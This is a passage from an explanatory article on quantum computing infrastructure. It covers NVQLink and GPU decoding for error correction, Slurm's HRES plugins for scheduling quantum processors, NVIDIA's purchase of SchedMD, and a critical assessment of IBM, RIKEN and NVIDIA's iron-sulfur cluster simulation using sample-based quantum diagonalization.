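A fast decoder also needs a fast connection to the quantum processor. NVQLink is NVIDIA's design for that connection, and Caldwell and colleagues explain it in terms of how quickly each part of the system must respond.

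The control electronics beside the quantum processor produce the pulses that operate the qubits. Their clock typically ticks every 4 nanoseconds, and they often share data over an internal network in about 300 nanoseconds. NVQLink connects these electronics to the "real-time host", a group of GPUs and CPUs for tasks that can take tens of microseconds, such as decoding and recalibration. A supercomputer that sends whole circuits to the quantum processor and collects the results can tolerate much longer delays.

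Caldwell and colleagues call the connection to the real-time host "tight coupling" because the host effectively becomes part of the quantum computer. The supercomputer can treat the quantum computer as a black box.

NVQLink runs over commercial Ethernet. In tests, a round trip took at most 3.96 microseconds, which would leave about 6 of the 10 microseconds typically allowed with superconducting qubits for everything else. The round trip would add almost nothing to the running time of TCBP-JOBS, which takes about 1,000 times as long to decode 12 rounds of the gross code.

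Caldwell and colleagues expect decoding to need a bandwidth of about one terabit per second in some machines. A gross-code module produces far less, 144 megabits per second, because each of its 144 check qubits gives one bit per microsecond. Some decoders do better with the raw strength of each readout signal, which takes perhaps 16 bits and raises the rate to 2.3 gigabits per second. At that rate, filling a terabit link would take more than 400 modules.

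Computing power could be a tighter limit. Caldwell and colleagues estimate that a neural decoder with 25 million parameters would need 50 trillion operations per second for each logical qubit at one round per microsecond. With a tenfold margin for other tasks, 100 logical qubits would need 50 quadrillion operations per second. TCBP's network is far smaller, but the search accounts for most of the computation in TCBP-JOBS.

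NVIDIA has since released the software for the link. In March 2026, Qblox, which makes control electronics, announced that it was using NVQLink to connect GPUs to Oxford Quantum Circuits' superconducting quantum computers (Qblox, 2026). It said its electronics were designed for feedback within a few microseconds. That figure describes the connection and does not come from a completed error-correction experiment.

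The best demonstration so far was on trapped ions. Quantinuum's Helios computer, unrelated to the FPGA decoder of the same name, used a GPU to decode Bring's code, which stores eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones. Howe and colleagues report that BP with OSD took a median of 67 microseconds. That is several times too long for a superconducting machine but a small fraction of a millisecond-long round on trapped ions.

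On 2 December 2026, Quantinuum (2026) reported a more demanding experiment, in which the decoder's results determined how a running computation continued. The program reached seven decision points with two options each, giving 2⁷ = 128 possible paths. At each decision point, Helios sent its data over NVQLink to an NVIDIA Grace Hopper system and received the corrected result in time to choose the next operation.

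In a separate benchmark, decoding reduced the error per layer of operations from 10.79% to 0.719%. This shows that decoding helps, but not that it needs GPUs, because a CPU that gave the same answers in time would have achieved the same reduction. Quantinuum has decoded in real time on CPUs since 2021 and moved to GPUs because it expects larger codes to need them. Bring's code is much smaller than the gross code, so the experiment is better evidence that NVQLink works as a connection than that it works at larger scale.

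### Does the Fermilab platform use NVQLink?

IBM has announced nothing to indicate that the platform decodes while the quantum computer runs. It wrote only that the platform "co-locates" NVIDIA's servers with IBM's quantum computers. The software connection it described, as reproduced in *IBM, NVIDIA and Fermilab join hands to advance integration* (2026), is an interface that lets Slurm allocate quantum processors. This scheduling determines when a job starts and doesn't provide feedback within microseconds.

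The partners' earlier connections to NVQLink don't settle the question. Fermilab helped guide its design, and ExecutiveBiz's *NVIDIA Adds CUDA-Q Logical to Open-Source CUDA-Q Software* lists Fermilab among nine national laboratories linked to the architecture. The same article also links 17 quantum processor developers to it. 01net's *Quantum e AI insieme* names 12 of those developers from the launch in 2025, and IBM isn't one of them. IBM could be among the other five, but its public plans for real-time decoding rely on FPGAs inside its own control system.

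Researchers could still use the machines together without a fast link. They could run small error-correction experiments on Nighthawk, send the syndromes to the GPUs and decode them seconds later. The results could help improve the next experiment, but they would arrive too late to determine the next gate in the current one.

### Learning the noise between runs

Those GPUs are well suited to keeping the decoder's noise model up to date, because this doesn't have to happen within microseconds. Out-of-date probabilities make TCBP-JOBS slower as well as less accurate. In the test where it treated all faults as equally likely at 0.2% noise, it took about seven times as long per shot as with the true probabilities, because BP failed more often and left more work for the search.

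To compare recorded syndromes with simulated ones, TCBP adds up the probabilities it gives each fault across all the shots in each set. It multiplies the fault's current error rate by the ratio of the recorded total to the simulated total, then repeats the comparison with the new rates. For example, if a fault has a current error rate of 0.1% and totals of 130 in the recorded data and 100 in the simulated data, its new error rate is 0.13%. If TCBP overestimates this fault by a fifth in both totals, the mistake largely cancels in the ratio.

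The number of repetitions mattered more than the amount of data. The 15-minute run that came within 2–3% of the ideal used 16 repetitions on 524,288 gross-code shots. At 0.2% noise, 16 repetitions on only 65,536 shots did as well in under two minutes on one of the two stored states tested. With only four repetitions, the logical error rate stayed roughly 20–30% too high, even with two million shots.

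A superconducting machine could collect 65,536 shots of 12 rounds in less than a second, not counting the time between shots. An ion trap with one-millisecond rounds would need 13 minutes, and its noise might change during that time. Noise learning therefore suits IBM's hardware better than the decoder does. The learned probabilities also work with any decoder, so a GPU could supply them to an FPGA running Relay-BP, although IBM's four-bit numbers would round them coarsely. NVIDIA has similarly proposed using GPUs to learn the noise and LPUs to decode.

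All these results come from simulations in which the program had a complete list of possible faults. On a real chip, it would have to attribute the effects of any unlisted fault, such as an error that strikes many qubits at once, to listed faults. At 0.1% noise, there were also too few logical errors to measure how close the learned probabilities came to the ideal.

### Discarding doubtful runs

JOBS bases its confidence score on the gap between the two best logical classes. Calculating that gap exactly would require finding the best correction in every class, and the gross code's 12 logical qubits give 2¹² = 4,096 classes. JOBS instead estimates the gap by recording the classes it finds during its search, which takes almost no extra computation. If it finds only one class, it gives the shot an infinite score, though some of those shots are still wrong.

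The 28-fold improvement from discarding 1% of gross-code shots applies to short experiments, since each shot covered only 12 rounds. If a longer computation discarded 1% of the remaining runs after every 12 rounds, 37% would remain after 100 such blocks and about 4 in 100,000 after 1,000.

The score is more useful in magic-state cultivation, where the machine can replace a doubtful state without restarting the main computation. Cultivation starts with a state in a small code, checks it repeatedly, and expands it into a larger code if it passes the checks.

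In a simulation of the smaller version of this process, TCBP-JOBS without a confidence cut-off accepted 54% of attempts, and about 1 in 700 of the accepted states failed the team's partial test for errors. Requiring a confidence score of at least 15 reduced the failure rate to about 1 in 240,000, while the share of accepted attempts fell only to 37%.

Matching can also use confidence scores, which makes the advantage of TCBP-JOBS much smaller than the factor of 2.1 to 4.7 it had without a cut-off. When both decoders could discard enough doubtful states to meet the same error limit, TCBP-JOBS accepted 37.1% of attempts in the smaller version and matching accepted 34.5%. In the larger version, with a stricter limit, TCBP-JOBS accepted 5.0% and matching accepted 4.4%. A factory would therefore get roughly 8–13% more accepted states per attempt with TCBP-JOBS.

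Howe and colleagues also report up to 2.8 times as many states per qubit, but that gain comes from combining TCBP-JOBS with a different code and looser rules for rejecting states early. Loosening the rules alone nearly doubled the acceptance rate of the larger version, to 9.75%. They did not test whether matching would gain as much from the same change.

Decoding time also matters here, because a state can't be used until the decoder has accepted it. The team's most productive small factory makes about 58 accepted states per 1,000 rounds, or about 58 per millisecond on a superconducting machine. If the decoder took a millisecond to check each state, the machine would have to store about 58 good states at any time, along with those the decoder would later reject.

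## Scheduling quantum processors with Slurm

A scheduler decides which jobs run on a supercomputer, when, and on which processors. It works on a timescale of seconds to hours, which is far too slow for real-time decoding. Slurm schedules jobs on more than 65% of the systems in the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers, according to NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm*.

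A supercomputer consists of many servers, called nodes, joined by a fast network. A user submits a job, which is a script with a request for resources, such as 16 GPU nodes for up to two hours. Slurm queues the job according to the center's priorities and allocates nodes when enough are free. It stops the job if the time limit is reached, and records the resources the job used so that the center can charge the right project.

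More of these centers now have QPUs to schedule. Báo Mới's *NVIDIA mở rộng Slurm, đưa máy tính lượng tử vào hệ thống* reports, citing NVIDIA, that nearly 30 supercomputing centers are deploying more than 50 QPUs and that the number deployed has grown almost sevenfold in five years. "Deploying" may include machines that centers have ordered but not yet installed.

### Why a QPU fits badly

Slurm treats GPUs as generic resources (GRES), which belong to a particular node. This suits a GPU, which sits inside a server, but a QPU is usually separate and serves many nodes. NVIDIA's *Integrating QPUs into Supercomputing Centers Using Slurm HRES Plugins* (2026) explains that registering a QPU as a GRES ties it to one node, so only jobs on that node can use it.

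A center can instead treat the QPU like a software license, a count that jobs on any node can draw on. *Quantum resources in resource management systems* (Bacher, Birmingham and colleagues, 2025) suggests this as one way to make Slurm account for the QPU. But the count only shows whether another Slurm job has the QPU. The machine may also be unavailable because engineers are recalibrating it or people outside the center are using it.

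Some centers reach their QPUs through the manufacturer's own service. At Oak Ridge, for example, OLCF's *IQM* directs users to the cloud platform of IQM, a Finnish company that builds superconducting quantum computers. That platform has its own queue. If Slurm has no information about such a queue, it may start a job whose quantum task must wait, leaving the GPU nodes idle.

### Hierarchical Resources

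Slurm's new method for scheduling QPUs is called Hierarchical Resources, or HRES. An HRES is a count, like a Slurm license, but it applies to a chosen group of nodes. In an example from *Hierarchical Resource (HRES) Scheduling*, by Slurm's main developer, SchedMD, 16 nodes share one QPU.

The "hierarchical" part lets administrators set limits at several levels. For example, if a QPU can serve four jobs at a time, an administrator could set a limit of four for the whole cluster and three for each half, so that jobs in one half can never take all four places.

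Slurm has included HRES since version 25.05, but version 26.11 adds plugins, which matter most for quantum computers. Each plugin is a short script in the Lua programming language that Slurm runs at fixed stages of a job. The script can check through the QPU's software whether the machine is ready, reserve it for a job and release it afterwards.

The script also needs a way to communicate with each maker's machine. Two open-source interfaces provide one:

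- The Quantum Resource Management Interface (QRMI) comes from IBM, Pasqal and several research centers. It has commands for acquiring a QPU, running tasks, releasing the QPU and monitoring it. Separate adapters translate these commands for each type of machine.
- The Quantum Device Management Interface (QDMI) comes from Munich. It also submits and controls tasks, and it lets software look up a device's changing physical properties and adapt to them, according to Munich Quantum Valley's *The Munich Quantum Software Stack (MQSS)*.

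Both projects have released HRES plugins, so a QPU maker can reuse one adapter at many centers instead of writing new software for each. It may need two adapters if some centers choose QRMI and others QDMI.

### One job from start to finish

Suppose a job needs 16 GPU nodes and a QPU. The user requests the nodes and a time limit in the script, and asks for the QPU as if it were a license. SchedMD gives this example:

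`sbatch --license='qpu:1[mode=fast,shots=1000]' my_script.sh`

1. **Submission.** Slurm passes the settings in square brackets to the plugin, which can reject the job if, for example, it asks for too many shots.
2. **Waiting.** The job joins the queue. In SchedMD's example, the plugin checks the QPU every 60 seconds. If the QPU is out of service, the plugin disables it in Slurm, and jobs that need it stay in the queue.
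3. **Reservation.** When the job's turn comes, the plugin tries to reserve the QPU before Slurm allocates the nodes. If the QPU's service is unavailable, the job goes on waiting and other jobs can use the nodes.
4. **Running.** Slurm sends the nodes the details of the reservation. With QRMI, the program then starts a quantum task, checks its status and collects the result.
5. **Release and accounting.** After the nodes have finished, the plugin releases the QPU. Slurm's job record lists the QPU among the resources the job held.

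The third step fixes a weakness of the older QRMI plugin, which acquires the QPU only after Slurm has allocated the nodes, so the nodes can sit idle until the QPU is available. The reservation has to be quick, though, because Slurm stops scheduling jobs across the whole cluster until the plugin returns. SchedMD advises moving slow work to a background step, but the job normally holds its nodes by then. Waiting in a vendor's queue during that step would leave the nodes idle again.

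A running job also can't release its QPU early, because Slurm doesn't allow changes to the licenses of a running job that holds an HRES. Slurm's records would therefore show an hour of QPU time for a one-hour job, even if its circuits ran for only a minute. A center that wants to charge for actual use needs data from the QPU's software.

### How much time the nodes spend idle

Suppose the job spends 20 minutes preparing circuits on its 16 nodes, one minute running them on the QPU and 39 minutes processing the results. One minute on the QPU is reasonable because the five million shots in the iron-sulfur simulation by IBM, RIKEN and NVIDIA would take 50 seconds at Nighthawk's top speed. Suppose also that a quantum task usually waits 30 minutes in the QPU's own queue.

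If Slurm starts the job without checking the QPU, the nodes are idle for 31 of the 90 minutes that the job holds them. This wastes 496 node-minutes.

If Slurm waits until the QPU is free and reserves it for the whole job, the nodes are idle for one minute, or 16 node-minutes. The user may not get the result any sooner, but other jobs can use the nodes while the job waits. But the QPU is then idle for 59 minutes of every hour.

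An administrator could set the QPU's count to ten, so ten such jobs could run at once and take turns on it. If their timing is random, each job has about a 14% chance of finding the QPU busy, and would usually wait less than a minute. This works only if the QPU's software can handle tasks from several jobs. According to Bacher and colleagues, that depends on how QRMI acquires the particular machine.

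The user could also split the work into three jobs, each starting after the previous one finishes. The GPU nodes then never wait for the QPU, but the program has to save its data and load it again, and the last job has to queue for nodes. If reloading takes all 16 nodes more than a minute, splitting uses more GPU time than reserving the QPU would, but it still leaves the QPU free for other users for 59 minutes.

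| Method | Idle GPU time per job | Most jobs per hour on one QPU |
|---|---|---|
| Start without checking the QPU | 496 node-minutes | 60 |
| Reserve the QPU for the whole job | 16 node-minutes | 1 |
| Let ten jobs share the QPU | about 17 node-minutes | 10 |
| Split the work into three jobs | none, but data must be saved and reloaded | 60 |

The best method depends on whether GPUs or QPUs are scarcer. A center with plenty of GPUs and one heavily used QPU should avoid reserving the QPU for whole jobs, even though whole-job reservation is the simplest way to use HRES.

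Splitting is a poor choice for algorithms that alternate between GPUs and a QPU many times. For example, 100 rounds of five seconds on the QPU and 30 seconds on the GPUs take 58 minutes as a single job. Split into 200 jobs, with a one-minute wait before each, they would take more than four hours. Sharing the QPU works better. Four of the 58-minute jobs would use at most 57% of its time, and none would wait more than 15 seconds at a time for the other three.

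These savings are calculated from assumed waiting times. IBM published no idle-time measurements with its announcement, so it is unclear how much a working center would save.

### How new is Slurm's support for QPUs?

IBM wrote that until now Slurm had "no native concept of a quantum processor", and that centers had to attach QPUs through plugins. With IBM's older plugin, documented in *SPANK plugin for QRMI*, users choose a machine by adding a `--qpu` option to an ordinary Slurm job. The plugin then handles access and passes the program the settings it needs.

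IQM (2026) announced in May that its own Slurm integration was running in production at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany, where IQM has installed four quantum computers. The integration uses QDMI and makes each quantum computer a Slurm node. *Practical HPCQC Integration with QDMI* (2026) describes the software and presents it as a way to avoid custom engineering for each machine, but does not present it as a solution to every problem of combining quantum computers with supercomputers.

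IBM's claim is fair in a narrower sense. Bacher and colleagues acknowledged that, with the older QRMI plugin alone, Slurm's scheduling algorithm does not account for whether the QPU is available. Administrators had to add a license count, a separate queue or a GRES entry to compensate.

Slurm 26.11 still has no built-in resource type for quantum processors. HRES is a general tool that can also limit how much electrical power jobs use, and "qpu" is a name the administrator chooses. Slurm passes settings such as the number of shots to the plugin without interpreting them. The useful change is that the plugin can now check and reserve an outside machine before Slurm commits any nodes.

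### Who has tried it

In the clearest demonstration, the Munich Quantum Software Company (MQSC) combined HRES with QDMI to schedule IQM's computers. IQM (2026) is still evaluating how HRES fits its own systems and plans to test it with centers as they upgrade Slurm. Its announcement lists Oak Ridge among the places where users already reach IQM machines through Slurm. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Oak Ridge's cloud instructions, since a center can offer both Slurm and cloud access.

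QRMI has a released plugin, but IBM did not name a center that uses it. Pasqal has connected NVIDIA's quantum software to its machines through QRMI and Slurm. Ur Rehman (2026) reported in *Pasqal Introduces New Integration with NVIDIA CUDA-Q* that the first installation would be at CINECA, an Italian supercomputing center. That report came out in March, before the HRES plugins were released, so it isn't evidence that those plugins work.

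NVIDIA also lists Alice & Bob and Quantinuum as adopters, according to Báo Mới. Alice & Bob had earlier worked with Britain's Hartree Centre on Slurm support for future QPUs. NVIDIA's list shows that the companies on it support the new method, but not that they have run jobs with it.

Version 26.11 was probably out by the end of November, although there seems to have been no public announcement of the final release by early December. In April, SchedMD's *Slurm CUG 2026* (2026) still listed the HRES plugins among ideas to which the developers had not fully committed. On 17 November, NVIDIA linked to a release candidate, a version for final testing. By 28 November, SchedMD's main documentation covered a programming interface that the draft release notes describe as new in 26.11. According to *Slurm version 25.11 is now available* (Garey, 2025), SchedMD updated the same documentation when it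 released version 25.11.

HRES may be out, but SchedMD still labels it a beta feature and warns that future versions may require centers to make major changes to their configuration.

### NVIDIA's control of Slurm

NVIDIA bought SchedMD, Slurm's developer, in December 2025 for an undisclosed sum. Slurm was then running on more than half of the world's top 100 supercomputers, according to Evertiq's *NVIDIA acquires Slurm developer SchedMD* (2025). In its announcement, NVIDIA promised to keep Slurm open-source and "vendor-neutral" and make it widely available across different kinds of hardware.

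The purchase gives NVIDIA a conflict of interest. It competes with AMD and Intel to sell processors to the centers that depend on Slurm, and it now employs the program's main developers. NVIDIA can decide which features and bug fixes come first, so support for a rival's hardware could fall behind even if the code stays open. Slurm's open-source license gives centers some protection, because anyone can copy the code and develop it independently. But a center that did this would need to find programmers who know the code well enough to maintain it.

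The risk seems smaller for quantum processors because NVIDIA doesn't sell QPUs and has little reason to favor one maker over another. Any maker can also write an HRES plugin without changing Slurm itself. But NVIDIA has a reason to make QPUs work well with its own GPUs and quantum software, so a better test of its promise will be whether centers that pair QPUs with AMD's GPUs get equally good support.

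## The iron-sulfur simulation by IBM, RIKEN and NVIDIA

IBM presented its iron-sulfur simulation as an example of quantum processors and GPUs sharing one calculation, the kind of job Slurm's new integration with quantum processors is meant to schedule. IBM, RIKEN and NVIDIA estimated the lowest possible energy of Fe4S4, a cluster of four iron and four sulfur atoms found in proteins. IBM reported a 79-fold improvement in accuracy over earlier runs. The new result came within 4.3 millihartree (thousandths of a hartree, a unit of energy for atoms and molecules) of one from density-matrix renormalization group (DMRG), a leading classical method that is still more accurate.

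### Why the cluster is hard to simulate

A molecule's lowest energy, or ground-state energy, helps chemists work out which structures are stable and how fast reactions go. To calculate it for Fe4S4, they treat most of the electrons as fixed and focus on those involved in bonding and magnetism. These electrons occupy orbitals, each of which can hold one spin-up and one spin-down electron. Chemists call the chosen electrons and orbitals the active space.

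*Closed-loop calculations of electronic structure on a quantum processor* (2025), an earlier study of the same cluster, uses an active space of 54 electrons in 36 orbitals. Each iron atom supplies five orbitals, for a total of 20, and the sulfur atoms supply the other 16. The new experiment's 72 qubits match this active space, since each orbital needs one qubit for spin up and one for spin down. Measuring a qubit as 1 means an electron with that spin occupies the orbital.

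The 27 electrons of each spin can occupy the 36 orbitals in about 94 million ways. Combining the two spins gives 8.9 × 10¹⁵ configurations, and the ground state has an amplitude for each one. Storing all the amplitudes at eight bytes each would take about 71 petabytes.

In Fe4S4, many electron configurations matter at once, which chemists call strong correlation. In many other molecules one configuration dominates, and chemists can treat the rest as small corrections. The sulfur orbitals in Fe4S4 are nearly full, which leaves about 22 electrons for 20 iron orbitals with similar energies. Electrons on the same iron atom tend to align their spins, while neighbouring atoms tend to have opposite spins. The four atoms can't all have spins opposite to one another, so there are six ways to choose which two point up. Two of the atoms also hold an extra electron, and there are six ways to choose those.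 Strong correlation has made iron-sulfur clusters a standard target for quantum computing, according to *Spin-adapted state preparation for quantum chemistry* (2026).

### How sample-based quantum diagonalization works

The team used sample-based quantum diagonalization (SQD), in which the quantum computer only picks out configurations that are likely to matter. A classical computer then calculates the energy from them.

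The quantum computer first prepares an approximate ground state. For a smaller cluster with two iron atoms, *Cluster-Adaptive Sample-Based Quantum Diagonalization for Strongly Correlated Systems* (2026) uses samples from a local unitary cluster Jastrow circuit, a type designed to capture, with relatively few gates, how electrons affect each other. The new Fe4S4 circuits had up to 4,000 two-qubit gates.

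Each measurement of all 72 qubits gives one sample configuration, and the team collected 5 million samples. Many must have contained errors. If each gate had, for illustration, a 0.1% chance of error, only about 1.8% of runs with 4,000 gates would be free of gate errors, or about 91,000 of the 5 million samples.

The software can detect many of the faulty samples because they don't have 27 electrons of each spin. It repairs them using the average number of electrons in each orbital. If a sample has 28 spin-up electrons, the software removes one, more likely from an orbital that is usually empty. This restores the right number of electrons but not necessarily the right configuration. If one qubit wrongly changes from 0 to 1 and another of the same spin from 1 to 0, the count stays correct and the software misses both errors.

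Next, the program splits the samples into spin-up and spin-down halves and pairs every spin-up half with every spin-down half. With 7,500 halves of each kind, this gives about 56 million configurations, many of which the quantum computer never produced. The program then builds a Hamiltonian matrix for this limited set and diagonalizes it to find its eigenvalues, which are energies. The lowest is the estimate of the ground-state energy. The solution also gives new average occupations, which the program can use to repair the samples again and repeat the calculation.

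A matrix with three configurations shows why the choice matters. The diagonal entries are the configurations' energies relative to A, in millihartree. The other entries show how strongly the Hamiltonian connects each pair.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −40 | −25 |
| B | −40 | 60 | 0 |
| C | −25 | 0 | 480 |

Diagonalizing different parts of this matrix gives:

| Configurations included | Lowest energy (millihartree) |
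|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| A and C | −1.3 |
| A and B | −20.0 |
| A, B and C | −21.0 |

Leaving out B raises the energy by almost 20 millihartree. Adding a configuration can only lower the SQD energy estimate or leave it unchanged, and the estimate is never below the true ground-state energy. A badly repaired sample therefore wastes computing time but can't make the estimate falsely low.

Diagonalization takes most of the computing. If 100,000 spin-up halves were combined with 100,000 spin-down halves, there would be 10 billion configurations, and a single list of their amplitudes would fill 80 gigabytes. The Quantum Insider's *IBM-led Research Teams Take Aim at Cracking Key Hybrid Quantum Computing Bottleneck* (2026) reported on work to speed up this classical step with GPUs, so that researchers could try larger problems without very long waits after each quantum run. The Fe4S4 team used GPUs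 in several systems, including RIKEN's ROQUO supercomputer. ROQUO has 540 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and is connected to an IBM quantum computer in Kobe, according to Quantum Computing Report. IBM did not say how many GPUs the simulation used or how long it took.

### A more realistic starting state

IBM credited the improvement partly to a new starting guess, which it described as "intentionally imperfect" but more realistic. The guess steers the quantum computer towards the configurations that matter most.

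A common starting point, with one spin-up and one spin-down electron in each occupied orbital, describes Fe4S4 poorly. Pairing the 22 iron electrons this way would fill 11 orbitals and leave nine empty. But the electrons repel each other, so in a more realistic configuration 18 orbitals hold one electron each and only two hold a pair. Reaching that configuration from the paired state means moving nine electrons, so a short quantum circuit that starts from the paired state may rarely produce configurations like it.

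IBM did not specify the new guess in its release. It could plausibly be a "broken-symmetry" state, in which two iron atoms have their spins up and the other two have theirs down. This guess would be imperfect because the real ground state has a total spin of zero and no preferred spin direction on any atom. But it would already have the iron electrons spread over separate orbitals.

### What the 79-fold improvement compares

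IBM compared the new result with "earlier runs of the same experiment" without identifying them. It also didn't define accuracy. The natural reading is that accuracy means the difference from the DMRG energy. The earlier difference would then have been

79 × 4.3 ≈ 340 millihartree,

or about 213 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). That is more than twice the energy needed to break a typical bond between two carbon atoms, so the baseline was far too inaccurate for ordinary chemistry.

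At least two experiments could be the earlier run. The first Fe4S4 experiment with SQD, published in 2024, used 77 qubits. Its active space of 54 electrons and 36 orbitals was the largest anyone had computed with a quantum processor at the time, according to *Machine learning for sample-based quantum diagonalization* (2026). The SQD experiments in the 2024 study used up to 6,400 nodes of Fugaku, RIKEN's main supercomputer.

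The other candidate is the 2025 closed-loop experiment, which used all 158,976 processors of the Fugaku supercomputer. Fugaku and an IBM Heron processor exchanged results during the calculation. In a talk on this line of work, *Large-Scale Quantum Chemistry Computations Using Quantum-HPC Hybrid Systems*, RIKEN's Tomonori Shirakawa listed improvements such as using earlier results to refine the circuit and adjusting the orbitals. The runs he described used about 16,000 nodes, so there may also have been an intermediate experiment.

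The 2024 run seems the more likely baseline. IBM described the full-Fugaku result as comparable with some leading approximate classical methods, which would be surprising for an error of 340 millihartree. This is weak evidence because some approximate methods do very badly on strongly correlated molecules.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the quantum computer. A better starting state would help, but so would a larger matrix, even with the same quantum samples. *Towards Quantum Computation of Bulk FeO* (2026) reports that, for iron oxide, adding configurations connected to the sampled ones through the Hamiltonian made the error extremely small. The paper attributes this to the calculation approaching a full classical diagonalization, rather than to the samples identifying a small set of important configurations. Fe4S4 has far too many configurations to include nearly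 all of them, but a larger matrix can still lower its calculated energy.

IBM made a similar comparison in *12,635原子を持つタンパク質複合体のシミュレーションを行う量子中心のスーパーコンピューティング*, an earlier account of protein simulations with the Cleveland Clinic and RIKEN. The company reported a 210-fold gain in accuracy at one step over the previous quantum-classical approach, but acknowledged that the method did not yet beat the best classical ones.

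### How good is 4.3 millihartree?

The gap of 4.3 millihartree is about 2.7 kcal/mol. Chemists usually aim for an error of at most 1 kcal/mol (1.6 millihartree), known as chemical accuracy. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold, and an error of 2.7 kcal/mol changes it almost a hundredfold. This comparison may overstate the problem, because a barrier is a difference between two energies and similar errors in both can cancel. IBM reported only one energy for Fe4S4, so it is unclear whether they would.

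The true error is probably larger than the gap, because DMRG isn't exact either. DMRG is a tensor-network method that arranges the orbitals in a line and represents the quantum state as a chain of matrices. It improves one or two matrices at a time while keeping the rest fixed, and sweeps back and forth along the chain until the energy stops falling. Larger matrices give a more accurate energy.

Like SQD, a standard DMRG calculation gives an energy at or above the true one. If a future SQD experiment finds a lower energy than the best standard DMRG calculation for the same active space, its result is therefore closer to the true energy, even though nobody knows the exact value. Researchers sometimes extrapolate DMRG results to infinitely large matrices, and those estimates can fall below the true energy. IBM did not say whether it used a standard or an extrapolated DMRG result.

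A classical method working alone did better on this problem, so IBM's claim that the result proves the "immense potential" of combining quantum and classical computing for problems that are extremely demanding for classical methods alone is too strong. The result does show that SQD has improved a great deal on a difficult molecule, but the Fe4S4 energy falls short of quantum advantage. When asked early in 2026 whether RIKEN could achieve quantum advantage within the year, Shirakawa said he couldn't know before seeing the results but was optimistic.

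Classical methods can also handle larger clusters. *Hunting for quantum advantage in electronic structure calculations* (2026) describes DMRG calculations on GPUs for iron-sulfur clusters with active spaces of 82 and 102 orbitals. Representing the 102-orbital space in the same way as Fe4S4 would take 204 qubits.

On 19 November 2026, three days after IBM's announcement, a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for a classical simulation of FeMoco. This cluster, which contains seven iron atoms and one molybdenum atom, helps bacteria turn nitrogen into ammonia. According to Eurasia Review's *Seven Iron Atoms And The Real Test Of Quantum Advantage*, the model had 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, and the calculation took 105 minutes on 1,280 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer. IBM's protein work with the Cleveland Clinic was a finalist for the same prize. The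 FeMoco result makes classical methods harder for quantum computers to beat, though it doesn't rule out a quantum advantage later.

### Does quantum sampling help?

Critics of SQD argue that sampling is an inefficient way to find configurations, even with a perfect quantum computer. In the three-configuration example, such a computer would return A in about 80% of its samples and C in only one in 500. Yet leaving out C raises the energy by 1 millihartree, more than half the margin for chemical accuracy. A large molecule has a huge number of configurations like C, many of them much rarer. One that occurs once in 100 million samples has only a 5% chance of appearing among 5 million, while the common ones appear repeatedly.

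Classical programs can look for important configurations directly. Selected configuration interaction starts with a few known configurations and uses the Hamiltonian to estimate how much each connected one would lower the energy. A simple estimate, starting from A, is the square of the connection divided by the energy difference, which gives 40²/60 ≈ 27 millihartree for B and 25²/480 ≈ 1.3 millihartree for C. The program can add both without sampling.

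This approach can miss important configurations far from where the program starts. The Hamiltonian directly connects only configurations that differ in the positions of at most two electrons, so the program may need many steps to reach a distant one. If the configurations along the way look unimportant, the program may discard them and never reach the distant one. A quantum computer could sample it directly.

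*Observation of Improved Accuracy over Classical Sparse* (2026) gives the strongest reply to the critics so far. It reports a problem on which SQD was more accurate than standard selected configuration interaction. However, the researchers constructed the Hamiltonian themselves, and two classical programs they designed for it could also solve the problem. The result shows that quantum sampling can beat the usual classical way of choosing configurations, but it doesn't show that this happens for Fe4S4.

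The available evidence for iron-sulfur clusters is less favourable. In *Which state are you converging?*, Vitale reanalysed published SQD results and found that the released quantum samples gave no better energy than random ones. The repair step may partly explain this. If it changes most samples to match the same average occupations, the final configurations may depend more on the repair than on the quantum computer. Vitale used earlier data, however, and the new starting state could have made the samples more useful.

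Vitale also questioned whether the earlier calculations had found the right state. Fe4S4's ground state should be a singlet, with a total spin of zero. Physicists check this with ⟨S²⟩, which is 0 for a singlet and 2 for a triplet, the next possibility. At the largest published matrix size, about 56 million configurations, the lowest-energy solution had an ⟨S²⟩ of 1.37 and an energy about 170 millihartree below the published value. If IBM's 79-fold figure uses that published energy as its baseline, classical reanalysis alone could have removed about half of the 340-millihartree gap, although the resulting state had the wrong spin.

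SQD can produce such mixtures when samples are missing. For example, a singlet of two electrons in separate orbitals, one spin up and the other spin down, combines both ways of assigning the spins in equal amounts. If the sample set contains only one of them, the solution is an equal mixture of singlet and triplet, with an ⟨S²⟩ of 1. *Spin-adapted sample-based quantum diagonalization with randomized time evolution* (2026) corrects this by adding the missing spin assignments before the final diagonalization. IBM did not give the spin of the new Fe4S4 solution in its release.

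Even useful samples may not require quantum hardware. *Efficient classical simulation of large-scale unitary cluster Jastrow circuits* (2026) comes with a program for simulating an iron-sulfur circuit from an earlier experiment. If a classical computer can sample from such a circuit efficiently, the circuit may still be a good way to choose configurations, but a quantum processor would at most make the sampling faster. The new circuits may, however, be harder to simulate.

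Sugimoto, Shirakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-based Quantum Diagonalization via Density Matrix Renormalization Group*, try to get more out of each sample by dividing a system into fragments, collecting the configurations seen in each one, and considering all their combinations. Five fragments with 100 configurations each give 10 billion combinations. DMRG then finds the lowest energy without listing them all. On clusters of benzene molecules, this method reached errors below 1 kcal/mol with far fewer configurations than direct diagonalization. One of the tests used samples from a Nighthawk r2 processor. Fe4S4 would be a harder test because its iron atoms interact strongly, whereas benzene clusters divide easily into separate molecules.

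The team could measure what the quantum computer contributes to the Fe4S4 result by running the same diagonalization with equal numbers of configurations from the quantum processor, a random generator and a classical selection program. The random samples would need to go through the same repair step as the quantum ones. IBM did not mention such a comparison in its announcement.
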